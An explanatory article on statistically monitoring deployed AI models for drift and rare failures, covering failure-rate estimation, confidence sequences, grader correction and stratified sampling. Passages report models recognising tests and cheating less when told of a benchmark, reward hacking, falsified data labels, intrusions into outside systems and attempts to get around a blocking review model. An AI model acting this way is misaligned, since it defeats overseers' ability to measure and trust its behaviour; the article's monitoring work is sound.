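# Detecting drift and rare failures in deployed AI models with limited monitoring resources

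## What a monitor of a deployed model measures and what limits it

Monitoring a deployed AI model means collecting and analysing data from the running system to check whether it still behaves as its operator expects. Ordinary software monitoring tracks whether a service is available, how fast it responds and how often it returns errors. A model can pass all of those checks and still give bad answers, such as a dangerously wrong drug dose in a technically valid reply. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes such cases as silent failures. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, only nine tested it in live production, and 45 offered no formal evaluation. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin,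 Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

A small random sample of a model's outputs will usually miss rare failures. Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, where an output is one response, decision or completed task. One output in every 10,000 is a serious failure, so 100 serious failures reach users each day. The operator pays people to check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs a day. On average they find 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 failures a day, or one every ten days, during which users encounter about 1,000. The checkers find nothing on roughly nine days out of ten, so a day without findings is very weak evidence that the service is safe.

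### Failure rates, labels and graders

The operator wants to know the failure rate, which is the probability that an output is a failure of a specified kind, given the traffic the model receives. The definition includes the traffic because the same model can fail often for one group of users and almost never for another.

A label is a trusted verdict on whether one output was a failure. Usually a qualified person must read the output and decide, but sometimes the verdict depends on a later event, such as a biopsy that settles whether a diagnosis was right. Labels are expensive, so operators also use graders, which are cheaper but imperfect automatic judges, such as a classifier or a second language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to monitor an AI agent as now common.

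A grader can read everything, which no team of people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, largely from tests and training, for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. A first automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew of and nothing else as severe.

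When failures are this rare, though, a grader's false flags can easily outnumber the real failures it catches. Suppose a grader in the million-output service catches every real failure and wrongly flags just 1% of the good outputs. It will raise about 10,000 false flags a day alongside the 100 true ones.

### Four reasons why a measured rate can move

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the model's behaviour or in the failure rate. To see where it comes from, it helps to write the failure rate as a sum over all possible inputs:

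failure rate = Σ (share of traffic made up by the input) × (probability that the model's output for that input is a failure)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the second factor the elicitation probability of an input. If every serious failure in the example service comes from questions about drug doses, these questions make up 1% of the traffic, and the model gets 1 in 100 of them dangerously wrong, then the overall rate of serious failures is 1% of 1%, the same 1 in 10,000 as before.

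A deployed model's failure rate can rise because its inputs change, even if the right answer to each input stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift or data drift. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100 questions about drug doses and on no other questions. If a flu epidemic doubles the share of dose questions from 1% to 2%, the overall failure rate also doubles, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, although the model hasn't changed.

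**A changed relation between input and right answer.** A regulator lowers the maximum dose of a common drug. Users ask what they asked before and the model answers as before, but some of its answers have become failures overnight. The usual name is concept drift. (The literature also has "label shift", and uses it inconsistently. For Dolin and colleagues it is a change in how common each right answer is, as when flu cases rise in winter; Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, apply the near-identical "label drift" to a change in the model's own predictions. Neither has to do with labels in the sense of verdicts on outputs.)

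**A changed model or serving system.** Dose questions are as common as before and their right answers are the same, but the model now gets 2 in 100 wrong. This can happen without the operator's knowledge when another company hosts the model. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out that providers update and replace models on their own schedules, and that such a change is harder to detect than a change in users' language because the input data may not change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which the provider removes or replaces the model. The operator's own engineers can cause the same problem by editing a prompt template or updating the documents that the model consults. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*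 (2026) lists both causes alongside new model versions.

**A changed grader** can make the failure rate appear to rise when it has not moved. Suppose an update causes the grader to wrongly flag 1.1% of good outputs instead of 1%. The daily count rises by about 1,000 flags, ten times the number of real failures, and on a chart the model appears to have become much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues guarded against this by setting the grader's instructions before a model's release and running the same procedure afterwards. If the grader is itself a hosted language model, keeping the instructions the same is not enough, because the provider can change the model without notice.

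A failure count can change because the model, the grader, the traffic or the right answers changed, and the count alone cannot show which. An operator can check for a changed model by sending it the same stored inputs again, and for a changed grader by running it again on old outputs. Comparing this month's inputs with last month's shows whether the traffic has changed. A change in the right answers is harder to detect because somebody has to judge old outputs again by today's standard.

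Drift can be harmful or benign. A harmful shift raises the failure rate above the level the operator has decided to tolerate, and a benign shift does not. Dolin and colleagues use one statistical test for whether the data's distribution has changed and another for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ. The null hypothesis of the second test is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ is the earlier performance and M₁ is the later performance. With enough data, the first test will detect almost any difference, however trivial, so it is a poor alarm on its own. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, makes the same criticism of monitors that treat drift as one global property of the data.

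A monitor that raises an alarm for every detectable change can raise one for changes that users consider improvements. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) tested monitors on notes that an AI scribe had drafted for a hospital's rheumatology department, from 60 days before to 60 days after a known update of the model. The monitors detected the change. The drafts had become more concise, so doctors less often had to restructure them or cut irrelevant material, and many of the rheumatologists called the new version an improvement.

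### What a monitor can spend and what it gets

Three resources limit a monitor, and labels are usually the scarcest. Dolin and colleagues write that labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable after deployment. Many operators therefore monitor the model's inputs and predictions as a proxy for the failure rate, although this proxy has the weakness just described.

A monitor can also send the model only a limited number of queries, because resubmitting stored inputs costs money and takes computing time. An outside auditor or a business customer who has access to the model only through a provider's interface may be able to examine it only by querying it.

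The last limit is stored data. Any before-and-after comparison requires a record from before, and privacy rules, cost or memory can limit what a monitor keeps. Even a developer with full access to its own service works with a partial record. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining conversations.

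An operator can use these resources to improve three properties of a monitor, but improving one generally makes another worse. Precision is how closely the monitor estimates the failure rate. The monitor should also have a long false-alarm interval, which is the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed, and a short detection delay, which is the time between a change and the alarm.

Precision is poor in the example service. Ten days of checking yield 10,000 labels and one expected failure, but the checkers would find none in over a third of such periods and three or more in about one in twelve, even if the true rate stayed the same. Improving either of the other two quantities worsens the other. Suppose the operator considers two rules, one that raises an alarm on any day when the 1,000 checks find at least one failure and one that requires at least two in a day. The average waits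 for an alarm are as follows.

| Alarm rule | Rate stays at 1 in 10,000 | Rate doubles | Rate rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in a day | 10.5 days | 5.5 days | 1.6 days |
| At least two failures in a day | 214 days | 57 days | 3.8 days |

The column for an unchanged rate gives the false-alarm interval, and the other two give the detection delay. The stricter rule cuts false alarms from about three a month to fewer than two a year and still detects a tenfold rise within the week. It is close to useless for detecting a doubling, because some 5,700 additional failures reach users during the 57 days before the alarm. Better rules add up evidence across days, but they face the same trade-off between false alarms and delay, and with one expected failure in ten days, they have little evidence to add up.

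### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Even extensive testing before release cannot establish a model's failure rate once and for all, partly because the tests are so much smaller than deployment. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed language models. They also show that a test can miss a failure simply because it is too small, even when its inputs come from exactly the same distribution as the real ones. In the example service, a test on 1,000 inputs drawn from real traffic would turn up no serious failures about nine times in ten, while the first day of deployment would produce a hundred.

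Test inputs seldom come from the same distribution as the inputs a model receives in ordinary use. Developers write, generate or select them because they are likely to provoke a failure. This suits stress-testing but distorts estimates of how often failures happen in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases across OpenAI's GPT-5 series in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts indicated the correct direction of change in seven of the 13 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

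Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the same findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

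Evidence is mixed on whether and how models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. It criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of which way those choices went. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it acknowledges is tentative, that added one line to a task telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%.

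In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable production situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Tests can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is in deployment, and because operators have no standard correction to apply, they have to measure the failure rate in deployment itself.

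Williams and colleagues propose a method for forecasting a model's failure rates before release. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the signal that its training rewards. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but counted 35.2 when they ran the same grader on production traffic after release. In a service with a million replies a day, that would mean 352 failures a day instead of the forecast 17. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering may reduce.

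## Estimating a failure rate from a random sample of outputs

The most direct way to measure a failure rate in deployment is to label a random sample of outputs. If the failure rate is a constant p and an operator labels n randomly drawn outputs without error, the number of failures in the sample follows a binomial distribution with mean np.

### No failures in n checks

If the failure rate is p, one check finds no failure with probability 1 − p, and n checks find none with probability (1 − p)^n. When n checks find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. At any higher rate, n checks would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

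(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and medical writers have discussed it since 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the 3 changes with the confidence level. At 99%, it becomes ln(100), or about 4.6.

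In the example service, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks without a failure, which is 30 days of work. The operator may well find a failure in that time. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, only one such month in twenty will pass without one. Even if the true rate is ten times lower, the checks will find a failure in about a quarter of months.

The rule also applies to subgroups, but it gives a much looser limit. If drug-dose questions again make up 1% of traffic, a clean month of 30,000 checks includes only about 300 of them, so the upper limit on the failure rate for dose questions is 3/300, or 1%. The model in the example fails on dose questions at 1%, so a clean month would barely rule that rate out. To get a tighter limit with the same number of labels, the operator has to check dose questions more often than a simple random sample would.

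### Exact intervals when failures turn up

With k failures in n checks, the estimate is k/n. The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any k. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would. These are the results for a month of checks in the example service:

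| Failures in 30,000 checks | Estimate per 10,000 outputs | 95% interval per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 to 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.6 to 6.1 |

The top row gives 1.2 rather than 1.0 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper limit. The usual shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work here because it gives an interval of zero width with no failures and a negative lower limit with one failure.

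The standard error of k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Divided by p, this is close to 1/√(np) when p is small, so relative precision depends only on np, the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 expected failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 1,000,000 checks, or 1,000 days in the example service, and the 95% interval would still run from about 0.8 to 1.2 per 10,000. Halving the relative standard error to 5% would require 4,000,000 checks.

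### What published counts imply

Developers often report safety results as a bare percentage. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives three examples. OpenAI's o1 system card reports that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. An anti-scheming study found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. GPT-6 Astra had a reported rate of 0.0% on a test of whether it tries to get around Auto-review, a second model that can block its commands.

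OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra made no such attempt, but its text does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit. The limit would be 1% with 300 runs and 0.01% with 30,000. The card does give counts for other tests. In one, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and an automatic monitor graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The card also reports tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The intervals below are exact binomial intervals, except for zero counts, which use the rule of three.

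| Result | Count | 95% interval or upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| o1, responses flagged as deceptive | about 170 in 100,000 | 0.15% to 0.20% |
| o4-mini version, misgrading | 0 in 2,800 | 0.11% |
| Astra, level 4 | 0 in 54,218 | 0.006% |
| Astra, level 3 or above | 34 in 54,218 | 0.04% to 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier model), level 3 or above | 73 in 54,218 | 0.11% to 0.17% |
| Astra, falsified data labels (Apollo) | 17 in 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
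| Astra, the same task with the harms explained (Apollo) | 0 in 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Astra, supply-chain attacks with internet use ruled out (AISI) | 2 in 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |

The improvement from Sol to Astra at level 3 is too large to be due to chance. However, the 2,800 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 935, which would mean over 1,000 failures a day in a service that produces a million outputs daily.

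Small samples are just as weak for comparing two models. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs of the original or the fine-tuned model typically produced no failures, so the researchers could not tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that it had, so they propose a method that uses less compute.

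These limits also depend on what the testers sampled. OpenAI cautions that a zero on one of its tests is limited evidence about other tasks. Repeated runs of the same scenario also provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different scenarios. If 2,800 clean runs consisted of 100 runs on each of 28 scenarios, the upper limit of 0.11% would hold for those 28 scenarios. The sample size for estimating the share of all similar scenarios in which the model reliably fails would be only 28, which gives an upper limit of about 10%. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the true upper limit is twice the calculated one.

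### Why daily recalculation breaks the guarantee

A 95% interval misses the true rate in at most 5% of samples if the operator fixed the sample size in advance. If the operator recalculates the interval every day and acts on the first one that looks alarming or reassuring, each calculation is another chance to miss the true rate. For a normally distributed estimate, ten evenly spaced calculations raise the chance of at least one miss from 5% to about 19%. A hundred raise it to about 37%, and with unlimited calculations a miss is certain.

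The rule of three can be abused in the same way. Suppose an operator restarts the count after every failure and waits for 30,000 clean checks in a row. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, this takes about 190 days on average. The operator will then declare, with apparent 95% confidence, that the rate is below its actual value.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem on simulated streams of 1,000 observations. They used a standard lower limit with a permitted error rate of 10%. The error rate stayed within 10% when they calculated the limit once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, but quickly exceeded 10% when they kept recalculating it. They also tried dividing the 10% among all the calculations, with ever smaller shares for later ones, which restores the guarantee but gave looser limits than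 the betting method described below.

A confidence sequence solves the problem by making a stronger promise. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … such that

P(the true value lies in Cₜ for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 95%

A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true failure rate at every sample size t simultaneously, whereas an ordinary interval gives that guarantee only for each t separately. The operator can therefore look at the results after every check and stop for any reason. This is also useful in evaluating language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator who pays for each query and wants to stop as soon as the estimate is accurate enough.

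Not every confidence sequence suits rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one with a half-width of

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the permitted error. With δ = 5% and 30,000 checks, this comes to about 1 percentage point, a hundred times the rate in the example service. Getting it down to 1 in 10,000 would take some 350 million checks. The formula belongs to a family, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, that allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, which is 1/4. The variance of a 1-in-10,000 failure is about 1/10,000.

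### A confidence sequence built from bets

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct sequences that adapt to the variance. For each candidate failure rate m, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against m. Before each check the gambler chooses a stake λ, using only the results so far. Let X be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. The check multiplies the gambler's capital by

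1 + λ(X − m)

If m is the true rate, X − m averages zero, so no choice of λ makes the capital grow or shrink on average. The stake must be small enough that the capital never becomes negative. Under these conditions, Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that the probability of the capital ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The operator therefore discards any m for which the capital reaches 20. The remaining candidates form a 95% confidence sequence, because the operator has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding the true rate.

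If a gambler bets that the true failure rate is below m = 1/10,000 and risks a share c of the capital on each check, then λ = −c/(1 − m). Each failure multiplies the capital by 1 − c. Each clean check multiplies it by 1 + cm/(1 − m), a gain of only about c/10,000.

| Share of capital at risk (c) | Clean checks needed to discard 1 in 10,000 | Extra clean checks needed after each failure |
|---|---|---|
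| All | 30,000 | no recovery possible |
| 3/4 | 40,000 | 18,500 |
| 1/2 | 60,000 | 13,900 |

A gambler who stakes all their capital on every check reproduces the rule of three exactly but goes bankrupt at the first failure. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping the stake at 1/2 or 3/4 of capital. With a cap of 1/2, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000 clean checks, twice as many as the rule of three requires. However, the operator can look at the results daily and continue after a failure. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, ruling out 1 in 10,000 with this cap takes about 70,000 checks on average. For a two-sided interval, the operator splits the starting capital between a gambler who bets that the rate is lower and one who bets that it is higher. Each half must then grow 40-fold, which raises the 60,000 clean checks to about 74,000.

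Howard and colleagues report that a confidence sequence is generally less than twice as wide as an ordinary large-sample interval, across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. Because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, offsetting a doubling in width would take four times as many checks.

*CELEUS* (2026) applies a related construction to language-model evaluation. It reserves part of the permitted error for the difference between a finite pool of test cases and the wider population. The same difference arises when a monitor samples from stored outputs, since the failure rate in last week's log differs slightly from that of the service.

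An operator who knows when monitoring will end can use a narrower interval than one that must stay valid indefinitely. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) limits the guarantee to sample sizes from a starting size m up to a fixed multiple of it, Δm. In the simplest version, the interval is the ordinary large-sample one with a larger multiplier in place of 1.96. For monitoring that starts after 30 days and ends after 360, so that Δ = 12, the multiplier is about 2.9. However, the guarantee is approximate and needs a large starting sample. After 30 days, the example service has only three expected failures, far too few for a normal approximation. The method is much better suited to more common failures, such as those that occur in 1% of outputs.

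### When the rate moves

The betting sequence assumes that the failure rate stays the same. If the rate drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend a confidence sequence from Howard and colleagues that covers the average rate over all checks so far. That average can hide a recent change. If the rate in the example service doubles after 300 days, the average will be only 9% higher 30 days later.

An estimate of the current failure rate has to give old data less weight or drop it. The simplest method is a fixed window, which averages only the last n checks. *Parameter Estimation in Abruptly Changing Dynamic Environments* (Hammer and Yazidi, 2019) explains that shortening the window removes stale results but makes the estimate noisier.

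Exponential weighting forgets gradually. After each check, the operator updates the estimate by

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × X

where λ is now a constant slightly below 1 and has nothing to do with the gambler's stake. The method needs to store only the latest estimate. Hammer and Yazidi give its long-run variance at a constant rate as p(1 − p)(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). An ordinary average of n checks has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the weighted estimate is as precise as an average of

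n = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ)

checks. This is its effective sample size. With λ = 0.9999 it is about 20,000, and it never grows, however long the monitor runs. The average age of the data, counted in checks, is λ/(1 − λ), which equals (n − 1)/2, the same as for a fixed window of n checks. Under a steady drift the two methods therefore lag equally far behind.

The best window length follows from balancing this lag against noise. Suppose the rate moves by d per check. The average of the last n checks reflects the rate about n/2 checks ago, so it is off by dn/2. Its variance is about p/n. The expected squared error is the sum

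(dn/2)² + p/n

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives d²n/2 = p/n², and so

n = (2p/d²)^(1/3)

Suppose the failure rate in the example service rises steadily from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 over a year, which covers 365,000 checks. Then d is 0.0001/365,000, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the best window is about 139,000 checks. The table compares this window with other lengths, using the starting rate for p and giving errors as percentages of that rate.

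| Window | Error from lag | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 checks (30 days) | 4% | 58% | 58% |
| 70,000 | 10% | 38% | 39% |
| 139,000 | 19% | 27% | 33% |
| 280,000 | 38% | 19% | 43% |
| 365,000 (one year) | 50% | 17% | 53% |

Even the best window contains only about 14 failures, and its estimate is typically off by a third of the failure rate. The exact length matters less, since halving or doubling it adds only 6 to 10 percentage points to the error.

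Checking more outputs a day reduces the error less when the failure rate is drifting than when it is constant. The rate moves less between checks, so the best window contains more of them, but the error falls only with the cube root of the number of daily checks. An operator who checks 1,000 outputs a day would have to check 8,000 to halve the error, compared with 4,000 if the rate were constant.

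The formula requires d, which the operator does not know. Belitser and Serra (2018), in *Online Tracking of a Predictable Drifting Parameter of a Time Series*, study a broad class of updating rules that includes exponential weighting. Their error bounds also depend on both the step size (here 1 − λ) and how much the tracked quantity varies, and they consider tracking infeasible unless that variation is limited in some way. In practice, the operator has to choose the fastest drift worth following and set the window for it.

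A window tuned to slow drift responds slowly to a sudden change. If the rate doubles overnight, the average over 139,000 checks takes 70 days to reflect half the increase and 139 days to reflect all of it. Exponential weighting with the same effective sample size gives recent checks more weight, so it reflects 63% of the increase after 70 days, but only 86% after 139. Hammer and Yazidi therefore combine a long-run average with an exponentially weighted one, and let the estimate jump when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Their test assumes that this difference is normally distributed, which they checked by simulation for rates from 10% to 50%. They already saw some asymmetry at the low end of that range, so the assumption would need separate validation for failures a thousand times rarer.

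## Choosing which outputs to check and correcting automatic graders

Random checks in the example service turn up about one serious failure every ten days. A grader can improve on this by pointing the checkers to outputs that are more likely to be failures. Suppose it has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of failures, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also flags 1% of good outputs. These are the figures for an average day:

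| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All outputs | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 0.9% of the flagged outputs are failures, a share called the grader's precision. Checking 1,000 flagged outputs a day still finds about nine failures, compared with 0.1 from checking 1,000 random outputs.

Checking only the outputs that the grader flags is a good way to find failures and fix their causes, but it gives no information about the ten failures a day that the grader misses. If a model update raised that number to 1,000, the reviewers would not notice.

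Graders can miss much more than 10% of failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model used to judge AI agents' handling of customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch it flagged nothing. When such a judge flags nothing, we can't put an upper limit on the failure rate unless people also check some outputs independently.

### Correcting the flag rate

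If the operator knows a grader's recall r and false-positive rate f, simple algebra turns the flag rate into a failure rate p. Flags come from failures and from good outputs, so

flag rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as graders. In the example, the flag rate is 1.0089%, and the formula returns exactly 1 in 10,000, but only if the operator has the right value of f.

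| Assumed recall | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected failure rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 12.2 |
| 90% | 1.1% | −10.2 |
| 80% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| 45% | 1.0% | 2.0 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate makes the corrected rate twelve times too high or pushes it below zero, while halving the assumed recall only doubles it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes a production system for content moderation, shows the same sensitivity algebraically. For rare violations, the relative error of the raw flag rate is roughly f/p, where f is the false-positive rate and p is the true violation rate. The system normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction once f reaches about 10% of the measured rate; in the example service, f is 99% of it.

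To measure f precisely enough for the corrected rate to have a relative standard error of 10%, people would have to label about 125 million good outputs. A plain random sample reaches the same precision with 1 million labels and no grader.

Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected grader beats human labels alone, assuming that it can grade an unlimited number of outputs. In the example, a grader with 90% recall would meet this condition only if it wrongly flagged at most about 72 good outputs a day, rather than 9,999. They also tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Both benchmarks test which answer people prefer, and neither outcome is rare.

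The same difficulty arises when an operator wants to show that the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flag rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the grader's recall and false-positive rate. A model passes if its flag rate is below the lowered figure. Suppose the limit is 2 in 10,000, the permitted error is 5%, and people have labelled 1,000 good outputs to measure the false-positive rate. The limit converts to a flag rate of 1.02%, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers this to 0.50%. With so few labels, the test protects the operator from certifying a bad model but would almost always refuse even a model that never failed, since its flag rate would still be 1%. The paper illustrates the method with a limit of 25%, to which it is much better suited.

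Some researchers use bounds on the grader's error rates instead of exact values. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that asking a language model the same question repeatedly, or asking several models, does not by itself reveal the true rate, because their errors may be related. Bounds on the error rates do give a range. If the operator knows only that f lies between 0.9% and 1.1%, the failure rate in the example could be anything from 0 to 12 in 10,000. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds such bounds to a statistical model of the human labels and the grader's verdicts. This made estimates more stable when there were few labels, but slightly biased them. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries set for a task, reports corrected figures only in a sensitivity analysis. Its main results are the violations that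 a mechanical check can confirm and the uncorrected total.

### When the grader's error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased when the failure rate changes, as long as the grader's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. This is an advantage for monitoring because an operator could measure those two rates once and reuse them.

A new version of the monitored model can break that condition, because the grader may find its outputs easier or harder to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well two graders judged answers to biology questions, using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate and equals 1 for a perfect grader. One grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, reusing one model's calibration for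 the other made the more accurate model appear, with high confidence, to be the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values before trusting any correction.

But a high J is not enough when failures are rare. The grader in the example has a J of 0.89, higher than any Fiedler measured on the biology or mathematics questions. Its corrected rate is still useless without a near-perfect value of f.

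Another correction replaces the false-positive rate with precision. The flag rate times precision gives the rate of flagged failures, and dividing by recall adds the missed ones:

1.0089% × 0.892% / 90% = 0.01%

*SCARCE* (2026), which uses this formula, notes that it is exact only if precision and recall stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for a grader that almost never flags good outputs, but not for the grader in the example, because its precision depends on the failure rate. If failures double to 200 a day, precision also roughly doubles, while the total number of flags rises by less than 1%. An operator still using the old precision would estimate 101 failures a day and miss almost all of the increase. Operators therefore have to estimate precision from fresh labels on flagged outputs.

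### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum j makes up a share wⱼ of the traffic and the checkers find kⱼ failures in nⱼ labels, the estimated failure rate is

Σ wⱼ × kⱼ/nⱼ

The weights matter because the sample deliberately over-represents risky outputs. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) illustrates this with 46,479 translations of Pali texts. A panel of language models labelled a sample of 3,000, including the 500 translations with the highest risk scores, and found major errors in 28% of those 500. The raw rate of major errors across the whole sample was 6.9%, but weighting each stratum by its true size reduced the estimate to 2.9%.

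In the example service, flagged and unflagged outputs are the natural strata. If πⱼ is the failure rate in stratum j, the variance of the estimate is

Σ wⱼ² × πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)/nⱼ

The operator can reduce this variance by choosing how many labels each stratum gets. Proportional allocation divides labels according to each stratum's share of traffic, so only 10 of 1,000 daily labels go to flagged outputs, and the variance is less than 1% lower than for a plain random sample. Neyman allocation minimises the variance by giving each stratum labels in proportion to wⱼ√(πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)), which in the example means 232 flagged and 768 unflagged outputs a day. The table compares several allocations after 30 days. Its last column applies the rule of three to the unflagged outputs, assuming the checkers find no failures among them.

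| Daily labels, flagged / unflagged | Failures found in 30 days | Standard error, per 10,000 | Upper limit on missed failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 990 (proportional) | 3 | 0.58 | 100 |
| 232 / 768 (Neyman) | 62 | 0.24 | 129 |
| 500 / 500 | 134 | 0.27 | 198 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 268 | cannot estimate the total | none |

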